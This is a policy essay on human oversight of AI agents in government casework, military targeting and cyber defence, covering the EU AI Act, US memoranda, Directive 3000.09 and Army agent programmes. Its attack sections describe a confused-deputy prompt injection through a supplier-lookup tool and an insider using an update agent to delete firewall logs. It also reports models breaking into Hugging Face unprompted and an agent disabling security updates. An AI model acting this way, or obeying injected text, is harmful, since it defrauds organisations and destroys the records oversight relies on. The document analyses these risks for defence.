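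Article 14 requires prior approval only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. An overseer must also be able to reverse a system's output. But by the time anyone looks, an agent may have acted on that output in several other systems, and Article 14 does not require the developer to make those effects reversible.

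The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act's consolidated text is therefore a safer source than the 2024 version for the date Article 14 applies.

The Act does not apply to systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If an army's AI intelligence agent later helps a police force with ordinary investigations, its use is no longer exclusively military, and the Act applies to the police use.

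In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 sets requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system still counts as high-impact if a person approves its output. The agency must test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system must also have a fail-safe that limits serious harm. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them for a particular use but must give written reasons. A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers the purchase of AI.

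M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems, whose rules changed in 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. That guidance had set minimum practices, including human oversight, for high-impact non-weapons uses. The new memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a replacement policy, which should match the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". It also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see all the rules that apply.

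Some of the duties remain in the memorandum itself. AI for national security must be "controllable", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. The definition does not require a person to do either, and it includes no duty to approve anything. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable at every level of command. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable or degrade a system on which the armed forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. A stop control held by the supplier would therefore breach the policy, which leaves the armed forces and agencies to maintain their own.

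### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the circumstances. This vagueness is defensible, since a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while a staff planning a strike on a building may have days, and one fixed rule would suit neither. But it also means that outsiders can rarely show that a particular level of judgment was too low.

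The directive does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. The directive instead requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. It also requires that trained operators have an interface they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

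Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, don't need senior review. Certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles are also exempt.

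The directive excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. Suppose an agent reads drone footage, intercepted messages and old reports, and ranks a house first on a list of proposed targets. An officer accepts the entry, and a crew fires a missile that homes in on the house. The directive covers the missile, which counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target, but it does not cover the agent, which did most of the selecting. If engineers had built the same ranking software into the weapon, the directive would have covered it as part of a semi-autonomous system.

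CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Such software would need testing, a clear interface and room for human judgment. The proposal would accomplish less than it seems to if the Pentagon classed software that only recommends targets as semi-autonomous, since that class does not require senior review. The new definition would also need a boundary, because maps, weather forecasts and fuel estimates influence strikes too. Just Security proposes a more modest change, in which the Pentagon would clarify where agents that propose courses of action belong in the present categories.

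The gap matters more for language models than for older military software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model within an autonomous weapon. If so, the directive doesn't regulate most of the publicly known military uses of these models.

Other rules still apply to them. The law of war binds the officer who orders the strike. The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, apply to decision support as well as weapons. They call for appropriate judgment and care, methods that relevant staff can audit, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But they are very general and lack the directive's approval process.

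A revision could change some of this. In the June memorandum, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the public one. Outsiders must rely mainly on that text because the department, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

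In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version of the directive would prevent friendly fire. His question about friendly fire covered targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which suggests that he expects the directive to address both. Draft defence bills in both chambers also dealt with autonomous weapons and military AI, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their path through Congress as uncertain.

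### A hundred harmless steps

Most of these rules are easiest to apply when one action is obviously serious. Suppose instead that a national housing agency uses an agent to check whether people who receive a rent allowance still qualify. For one tenant, the agent takes a hundred steps: 70 searches, 20 comparisons, nine notes added to an internal file, and a final step marking the case "probably overpaid". At step 12, it finds that the tenant's adult son receives mail at her address and wrongly records him as living there. Many of the later steps look for his income and find it, so the file is thorough but based on a mistake. An official reads a one-paragraph summary and signs a letter ending the allowance.

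Considered individually, none of the hundred steps clearly needs a person. Ninety only read or compare. Staff can delete the notes or reset the case with a click, so these steps arguably meet the Government of Canada's exception for changes that have little impact and are trivial to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend grading actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which leads to much the same result. The letter is the first action that plainly requires approval, and the official approved it.

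Critics can argue from such a case that rules written for single decisions fail when agents do the work. Those rules depend on someone weighing the evidence and deciding at a particular moment. Here the agent settled the matter gradually by choosing what to search for and what to record, and the official saw only the result. Errors also accumulate over many steps. If each of a hundred steps is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all are correct is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Most errors would be harmless, but the official cannot tell from the summary whether a particular one was. A department that found approvals inconvenient could also divide a serious action into parts too small to require approval. The six cyber agencies acknowledge part of the problem, warning that agents may combine actions in unforeseen sequences that turn minor errors into major ones.

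The housing agency can avoid grading each step separately by starting from the consequence, a tenant's loss of an allowance, and working back to the findings that would be enough to cause it. Who lives in the home is clearly one of them. The agent would then have to stop at step 12 until a person had confirmed that the son lived there, perhaps by asking the tenant, and the search for his income would never have begun. The official would also need to approve the letter, but by then the most important fact would be settled.

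Existing rules allow this, and some nearly require it. The cyber agencies let designers and operators choose the approval points. The Digital Transformation Agency wants a human to be accountable even when agents reach a decision over multiple steps. Canada's binding Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which is separate from the guide on agents, sorts decisions into four levels by impact and requires a person to make the final decision at the top two. M-25-21 would treat the rent agent as high-impact because its output is a principal basis for ending the allowance, even if each step is small.

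The EU AI Act also classifies systems by their purpose, but a system that performs only a preparatory task for an assessment can fall outside the high-risk class. A supplier might argue that this exception covers an agent that gathers and sorts records. However, the exception does not apply to systems that profile people, and the rent agent evaluates a tenant's finances and household from personal data. The agent would therefore probably count as high-risk, and Article 14 would apply to all hundred steps.

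The reply is persuasive for civilian rules. The critics are right about tests that look at one action at a time, but a department can add approval points based on consequences without waiting for a new law. It has to know what those consequences are, though, and they can change. If a colleague later sets the payment system to suspend everyone marked "probably overpaid", a status that staff could reset with a click becomes a decision to suspend payments, even though the agent works exactly as before. The designers also have to foresee which findings matter, which is difficult when the agent may take a different route in each case. A limit on the number of findings would help. For example, the agent could be required to stop once it had recorded three findings of any kind against the same person.

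In a military version of the case, the hundred steps would end with a house on a list of proposed targets, and the mistake at step 12 might be about who lives there. Under Directive 3000.09, the officer would select the target by accepting the entry, and the directive would not require anyone to check the steps that led to it. The Pentagon could require a person to confirm who lives in the house before the agent continues, and some commands may already do so.

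## Data analysis and casework

Public bodies mostly use AI on records and documents to search, summarise and draft. In the systems officials have described publicly, a person usually signs off the result before it has any effect outside the organisation. How well this works as a check depends on how much of the underlying material the person has read.

### Reports, classified files and military logistics

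The Pentagon's best-known claim about saving time comes from its technology chief, Emil Michael, who says AI can draft a required report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*). The need is real, because Congress required about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from about 500 in 2000. The software produces a draft from relevant papers that an official loads. It changes no records, and the official remains responsible for what goes to Congress.

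Michael did not say whether the five hours include checking the draft. If the papers came to 1,000 pages, reading them at two minutes a page would take about 33 hours, so anyone who finished in five would have to know the papers already or trust the software's selection. There is also little evidence about quality. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, said a short-staffed team had told him its AI-generated report was its best in five years, but he did not identify the report, and the team was judging its own work.

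In October 2026, the Pentagon ordered a pilot that could give AI a larger role. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, called for a small trial, within six months, of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), software that helps to classify information. By late November, the Pentagon was rolling out ACME, according to *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (Federal News Network, 2026).

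Hundreds of officials can make the original decision to classify information. According to an Air Force notice, their present methods lead to outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, 100 full-time reviewers would need about 13 years to read them.

It is less clear what ACME may change. Feinberg wants it eventually to be "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a register of decisions that officials make and sign, which would be a modest reform, or it could mean that ACME proposes each decision and an official confirms it. Executive Order 13526, whose rules ACME has to apply, reserves original decisions for officials with written authority, so a person presumably has to sign either way. The state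 of the technology is also uncertain. The memo credits the Air Force with creating ACME, but IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* shows that less than six weeks earlier the Air Force was still asking companies whether they could meet its requirements.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He worries that AI could misclassify the rest faster than people do, without anyone noticing. An adversary could also combine several individually harmless releases to work out a secret, and a reviewer who approves one page at a time would struggle to prevent that. PIDB (2024), a presentation for the US Public Interest Declassification Board, envisaged software that would predict some exemptions from release. Others would always need human review, but the software would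 supply the context and so choose much of what the reviewer saw.

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the armed forces, already uses software to make such choices. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command put data specialists in its operations centre, where they built about 33 applications in two weeks. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes a tool that read incoming State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarised those likely to affect military transport, such as cables about base access or overflight restrictions. The specialists then extended it to data on aircraft and cargo. Each morning the commander, General Randall Reed, could ask what had happened in the past 24 hours and get a summary, including the number of late movements, in about 15 seconds, whereas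 four or five people had previously needed hours to prepare one.

By this account, Reed and his staff, not the software, decide whether to change orders or flight plans. He said in DefenseScoop's *Transcom turns to AI-enabled logistics, data-driven planning as Middle East disruptions intensify* (2026) that "smart" systems were helping to speed up "the development of options and decisions". However, a morning summary, unlike a report to Congress, shapes what the commander knows without anyone having to sign it.

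Staff can check the number of late flights against the flight data. The cable tool is harder to check because the adviser does not see the cables it leaves out. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, who accepts that AI can speed up research and searches but says automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". Judging which cables matter to a mission seems closer to analysis than to search.

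### Benefits, appeals and tax

Nevada is introducing a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. A state employee still holds the hearing. Carson Now reports that software run by Google then reviews the evidence, checks it against state law and writes a ruling, which a person must approve. The software takes up to five minutes, while an employee takes three hours on average, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. A spokesperson told Carson Now that a further step, apparently the human check, could add 10 to 30 minutes.

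Half an hour may be enough to review the draft if the person signing it also ran the hearing, since they will remember testimony that it leaves out. A colleague who was not there would have to read the transcript, and probably could not do so properly in that time. Skip Daly, a state senator, fears that staff will get used to the tool and then comfortable with it, which is roughly how automation bias develops.

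NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the early results of Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals "nothing short of transformational" and cited response times up to 75% shorter. Six months later, the Associated Press reported in Arab Times' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026) that disappointing accuracy had delayed the $2.6 million tool and that the state was only then rolling it out.

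In Riverside County, California, about a dozen staff are trying out an agent that fills in benefits applications, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026). In Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the 'human relationship'* (2025), such an agent searches the county's case records for the client's details, enters them in the form and lists any fields it could not complete. The caseworker can change any field and reviews the form before submitting it. This is a good use of an agent because checking its work takes little effort. A blank field is easy to see, and the client may be in the room to point out that a phone number is out of date.

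The IRS, the US tax agency, uses Salesforce AI agents to help its staff handle customer requests. A Salesforce executive told Axios (*IRS deploys AI agents*, 2025) that such agents may not make final decisions or pay out money. Those limits rule out the most obvious harms, but they do not by themselves determine what an agent may write in a taxpayer's file, which an official may later rely on to decide the case.

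In May 2026, a similar assistant for benefits caseworkers in Britain was still a proposal and could not change anything. *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (Horton, 2026) reports that it won £50,000 of technical support in a civil service competition.

### Backlogs, consistency and human error

AI agents that handle cases should be compared with the overworked public offices that handle them now, which are often slow and make mistakes. When the pandemic began, unemployment claims in Nevada rose from about 20,000 a week to 200,000, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites a fall from 90% to 52% in the share of US unemployment payments that arrived on time. It also cites estimated error rates of 20–40% in a federal workers'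 compensation system and 44% for refusals of food benefits. The 44% may include faulty notices as well as wrong outcomes, but even half that rate would be alarming.

AI is also increasing the workload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists 84 possible cases, from 11 jurisdictions, of AI helping to cause a surge in applications, complaints or claims. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, had 55% more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blame AI-generated claims. Charging a fee would reduce the numbers quickly but would also deter people who have good claims but little money. Processing claims faster would be fairer if the decisions were sound.

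Magesh and colleagues tested one such tool in Colorado with a control group, which few public bodies have done. Eight officials who decide unemployment claims worked through 200 old cases of people who had left their jobs. In alternate weeks they had help from an AI model, which suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for the worker or the employer. Senior staff then compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them. All eight officials called the tool useful. But it saved an average of four seconds per case, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the senior staff found no clear difference in quality.

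The tool would have looked much better without a control group. In 54% of comparisons, the senior staff preferred the model's unedited questions to the ones officials had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the originals, although with only 90 comparisons this difference could be chance. But they also preferred what officials in the trial wrote without AI to the originals, by 56% to 26%. The officials in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had more time, or taken more care because researchers were watching.

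The Pentagon's 200-hour figure and Nevada's three-hour figure also come from comparisons with past practice. A reduction from 200 hours to five is too large for extra care to explain, but neither comparison shows whether the work is as good as what staff could produce with the same attention and better conventional software.

The trial's most hopeful result was greater consistency between officials. Two of them wrote worse questions than their colleagues without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Both said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Two people are too few to be conclusive, but the result deserves a larger trial because a claimant's chances should not depend on which official handles the case. The trial used a small 2024 model that could run on the state's own secure computers. Current models are far more capable, so the trial is weak evidence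 of what they could do.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a care worker leaves her job and claims unemployment benefit. Her file has 60 pages, and on page 41 she mentions that she was often the only carer on a night shift, which might count as a good reason for leaving. According to the agent's summary, she resigned on 3 March after a disagreement about shifts and had no other job to go to. Each statement is true and has a page reference, but the summary leaves out that she often worked nights alone. An official checks every reference, finds no mistake and refuses the claim.

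If the agent had invented a fact, the official could have caught it by checking the file. To catch the omission, they would have had to read all 60 pages to discover that page 41 mattered, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that agents should show where the key parts of a response came from. This protects well against inventions, but it does almost nothing to reveal omissions. The official made the decision, but the agent had largely determined it by selecting the evidence. An agent that also chooses which records to search has even more influence, because a relevant document may never reach the file.

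Clerks' summaries for decision-makers have always left things out too, but the omissions vary from clerk to clerk, whereas a single agent can miss the same kind of remark in thousands of files. Once somebody notices the agent's fault, though, the department can correct it everywhere at once, which is much easier than retraining hundreds of clerks.

Showing the claimant the summary before the decision is probably the cheapest partial remedy. The care worker knows what she wrote and why she left. But some claimants won't reply, and those least able to may have the most to lose. A department could also use another agent to search the file for evidence against the draft decision, although an agent built on the same model might miss the same page. When the file is classified, showing the summary to the person it concerns is usually impossible.

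### What a spot check can find

Public bodies cannot reread every file, so they check samples. In the United States, federal and state teams audit a random selection of unemployment benefit decisions every quarter.

Suppose an agent writes 2,000 case summaries a month and 1% of them are wrong, which affects 20 people. An official picks 50 cases at random and rereads the complete files. Each summary has a 99% chance of being correct, so the official has about a 61% chance of finding no errors that month (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

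A check of 50 summaries could also find no errors even if the agent were much less accurate. If nearly 6% of the summaries were wrong, affecting more than 100 people, this would happen about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the original 20 errors, the official would need to reread about 280 files. At 45 minutes each, that would take 210 hours a month, compared with 1,500 hours for all 2,000. On average, the official would find about three of the errors, leaving about 17 people with a wrong summary.

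This assumes that the official recognises every error in the files they reread. An official who recognised only half the errors would find none in a sample of 50 about 78% of the time. One who read only the pages cited in the summary would miss the care worker's night shifts however many files they sampled. A department can improve its chances of catching harmful errors by rereading more refusals than approvals, since a wrongly refused claimant loses money they need.

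Departments that adopt agents because they are short of staff may not have 210 hours to spare. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts. Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks continuously. Both are sensible security measures, but network monitoring would not reveal that a summary had left out page 41.

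Sampling works much better for common faults. If one summary in five were wrong, a careful check of 50 summaries would miss the problem only about once in 70,000 attempts. The worst known failures in automated casework involved common faults, and officials had many chances to find them.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared what benefit recipients had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Where the two differed and the recipient did not supply other evidence, software spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. But entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The government unlawfully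 claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Officials could have checked payslips or used their legal powers to get pay records from employers, as they had often done before. Under the scheme, recipients instead had to find payslips that could be several years old. Departmental lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. From 2017 members of an administrative tribunal rejected debts based on it, but the tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the government neither appealed nor changed the method. The government conceded only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case. A royal commission set out the history in 2023.

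In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a self-learning model from 2013 to give applications a risk score, but officials still reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. The officials were not told why an application had scored high, so they began each review with a suspicion they could not test.

The model was only part of the cause. Fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents, and the authority reclaimed a full year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Officials could have asked parents for what was missing. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had debts of tens of thousands of euros.

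Courts were even slower to correct the Dutch practice. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The tax authority did not act on a critical 2017 memo by one of its own lawyers, and parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Michigan had a comparable failure with a model it introduced in 2013 to detect unemployment fraud. Magesh and colleagues note that the model led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000.

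An agent could have avoided Robodebt's central mistake by looking for payslips, writing to employers and noticing that someone had worked for only half the year. But an agent's own mistakes would be harder to put right. Robodebt applied one formula, so after the government conceded that averaging was unlawful, officials could identify the debts that relied on it and refund them. An agent may handle two similar files differently, so somebody would have to reread the files to find out whom it had harmed.

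The Dutch affair is the closer parallel for departments that plan to have an official approve an agent's work. A person reviewed the high-risk applications and the system still failed, partly because the reviewer could not see why those applications had been selected. Other departments need to hear about such failures, but in the United States they often may not. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that the agencies were not systematically recording what they had learned. All four agreed to change their policies.

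### When an attacker uses a trusted agent

Deliberate abuse can be even harder to find than an omission. Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describes an attacker exploiting a procurement agent's broad permissions, which nobody has reviewed since the start. Other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's results. A payments agent, for example, might release money for any invoice that the procurement agent had marked as approved.

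An attacker gets in through a minor tool that an AI agent uses, perhaps one that looks up suppliers' addresses. The tool cannot move money, but the agent reads its replies, and the attacker words them so that the agent changes a contract and approves a payment. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little authority gets a trusted party to use its greater authority for them. No alert sounds and the log looks normal, because the agent has permission for everything it does.

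A spot check would probably pass the payment as well, because the attacker had already altered the contract to match the invoice. To catch the fraud, the reviewer would have to compare the payment with something the agent could not edit, such as a signed paper copy of the contract, or call the supplier on a number from an independent source. Casework has the same weakness if an agent can edit case notes as well as summarise them. An error or an attack can then make the file match the summary, and even an official who rereads all 60 pages will find nothing wrong.

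The agencies recommend checking permissions each time an agent acts, and using separate agents for reading and acting. Checking each action would stop the fraud only if the rules depended on the circumstances, for instance by barring an agent from amending a contract and approving a payment under it on the same day. Separating the jobs gives more dependable protection. An attacker could still trick the reading agent into writing a false summary, but that agent could not alter the contract that proved the summary false.

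## Cyber defence

Armed forces and cyber agencies say their main reason for letting defensive agents act before anyone has approved each step is that an intruder keeps working in the meantime. An official who doubts an agent's summary of a benefit claim can usually wait a day for the file, but a network defender may not have that long. This time pressure justifies acting without prior approval better for some defensive tasks than for others.

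### From finding a flaw to patching it

The times in this table are approximate, and a very sensitive system would shorten most of them.

| Task | How fast it must happen | Cost of a wrong action | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Days or weeks, before an attacker finds them | Time wasted on false reports, or a flaw left open | Yes |
| Sorting alerts | Minutes | A dismissed alert can hide an intrusion | Yes, if someone reopens it in time |
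| Investigating | Minutes to hours | Staff clean the wrong machine or overlook one | Mostly, since it consists of reading |
| Isolating a machine | Seconds to minutes | Someone loses the use of a healthy machine | Yes, but not the lost working time |
| Patching | Hours for systems that face the internet, otherwise days | A bad patch can break many machines at once | Usually, though sometimes only by hand |

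Agents are good at finding software flaws, and they need little freedom to do it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that searched software for flaws and wrote patches without human help. DARPA reported that in the final, in August 2025, the seven systems together found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Current models are much more capable. However, the systems worked on copies of the code, where a bad patch harms nobody, and maintainers can read a proposed patch before releasing it. The challenge is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up repairs, but it does little to support letting an agent change a live network unsupervised.

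Real intrusions are so rare that most of the alerts flagged by an accurate agent can still be false. Suppose a network produces 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from real intrusions. An agent that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. Putting those 109 at the top of an analyst's queue saves the analyst a lot of work, but if the agent isolates the 109 machines, about eleven in twelve of them will be healthy.

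An agent investigating an intrusion reads logs, files and messages that the intruder may have written, so it is exposed to prompt injection, even through a file name. An agent with read-only access can at worst mislead the analyst.

Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network so that an intruder cannot move from it to others. The *2025 Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike put the average time between an intruder's entry and first move to another machine at 48 minutes in 2024, and the shortest at 51 seconds. An analyst on duty can respond in less than 48 minutes, but nobody can reliably read an alert, think about it and approve a response in 51 seconds.

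Patching is slower but riskier. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (6 July 2026) advises organisations to patch internet-facing services automatically if the risk of a bad patch is acceptably low or the patch is easy to roll back. It also asks boards to tolerate more brief outages so that patching can happen quickly. The best-known bad update came from CrowdStrike itself, which in July 2024 sent out a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand because they could not start up to receive a correction.

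An agent that installs patches can also do harm through its other permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies describe an update agent with write access to most of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch to every device and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the deletion goes through because the agent's own permissions allow it and nothing checks the insider's.

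The patch may well be urgent, and staff can normally remove it later. Deleting firewall logs is not urgent, and unless a copy exists elsewhere, it destroys the organisation's record of what the insider did. The agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, which would prevent the deletion. They also warn of the opposite failure, in which an agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarting machines.

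### Task Force Lexington

US Army Cyber Command, which operates, defends and attacks networks, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train agents. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* reports that a group of eight to ten service members and civilians had agents imitating human work within about 45 days. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said 17 "agentic mission elements" were searching the Pentagon's network every day by August. Other agents simulated attacks to test the defences. The command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs.

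The task force gives each agent a work role, such as data engineer or host analyst, and a job qualification record, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*. The agent trains to the standard required of a person in that role. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) adds that the agent then practises in a sandbox, a closed test network, before it starts on the Army's part of the live network. There, human operators check its work and retrain it before moving on with it to the next task. As agents learn, the command loosens their limits. By October, the task force had "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team, a defensive unit, made up of agents.

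Much of this is good practice, and it matches the graduated autonomy that the six cyber agencies recommend. Checking the agent after each task protects less if the tasks are long, and the Army has not specified their length. The comparison with recruits also fails for retraining, because fixing one fault in a model can change its behaviour elsewhere, whereas a soldier who learns to avoid one mistake rarely forgets the rest of the job. Strictly, the agent should qualify again after each round of retraining, but the public accounts do not mention this.

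In October, Eubank said none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point". His statement is the only public evidence for this. The command has not published how many tasks the agents have completed, how often operators corrected them, how many false alarms they raised, or whether they can change anything on the network or only read it. It also has not defined "strayed". Eubank had described in August what happens when agents make mistakes, so he presumably meant something narrower than making a mistake, such as leaving an assigned task or network.

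Even if the statement is accurate, the record is short. Suppose each of the 17 elements ran once a day for the 54 days between Eubank's August and October remarks, or 918 runs in total. If none strayed, the true rate could still be as high as about one run in 300, at 95% confidence. At that rate, one of the 17 would stray about every 18 days. The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any run that strayed.

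The command has published a performance figure for an earlier tool. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the tool's prototype had an 87% success rate in detecting malicious activity. It does not give a false alarm rate, which would matter at least as much to anyone considering whether to let such a tool act.

### Project Griffin

Task Force Lexington's agents search the network, and Project Griffin is meant to respond to what the Army's sensors find there. Griffin grew out of an April 2026 exercise, which Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes as an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Fourteen companies took part. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says in AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* that the scenario involved thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. He chose three projects,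 including Griffin, from about 20 ideas.

The core of Griffin is the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It will take in security alerts, separate threats from false alarms, and act through the Army's existing security tools when the evidence passes a set threshold. IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* mentions isolating machines and blocking traffic, while DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching. Administrators must be able to set and audit "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. The Army also wants an audit trail of every action, an "undo" function, and a master kill switch that stops pending actions at the higher response levels within seconds.

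These requirements are sensible and more specific than most of the official guidance. But the kill switch applies only to pending actions, and software that works at machine speed will not leave many actions pending for long. The undo function matters more, though it will work better for a firewall block than for a patch that stops a server from starting. The thresholds also need testing to check that about 95% of the actions IRON takes at 95% confidence are right, especially since attackers will try to make the software assign high confidence to wrong conclusions.

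Pugh says the agents will respond together with a human operator, and perhaps one day without one, but acknowledges open questions of law and policy. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worries that an adversary could attack the agents and use them to get in.

*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Army received more than 100 submissions and chose two companies for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. One of them, Amazon Web Services, had taken part in the April exercise. That is not improper, but it means that some of the companies that helped the Army work through the threat were also selling defences against it. The Army has not published results from the pilot.

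### The argument from speed

The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* calls speed the command's "primary weapon", and Sok says the Army responds at human speed but needs to respond at machine speed. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Attacks move faster than people can approve responses.
2. Delay costs more than error.
3. Therefore, agents must act alone.

There is good evidence that AI has made attacks faster. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a British government test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in some of its runs. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke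 into Hugging Face's systems without being asked to. The Directorate warns that attackers may develop a way to exploit a flaw within hours.

An attack that takes hours still leaves time for a person to approve one response. The British test network also had no active defenders and no alarms, and the model often got stuck where the testers had divided the network into segments. The first premise is often false for a single intrusion during working hours. It is more convincing at night, when a small organisation may have nobody on duty, and when many attacks happen at once. If approving a response takes five minutes, 5,000 simultaneous attacks would need over 400 hours of an analyst's time.

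### The PHP emergency

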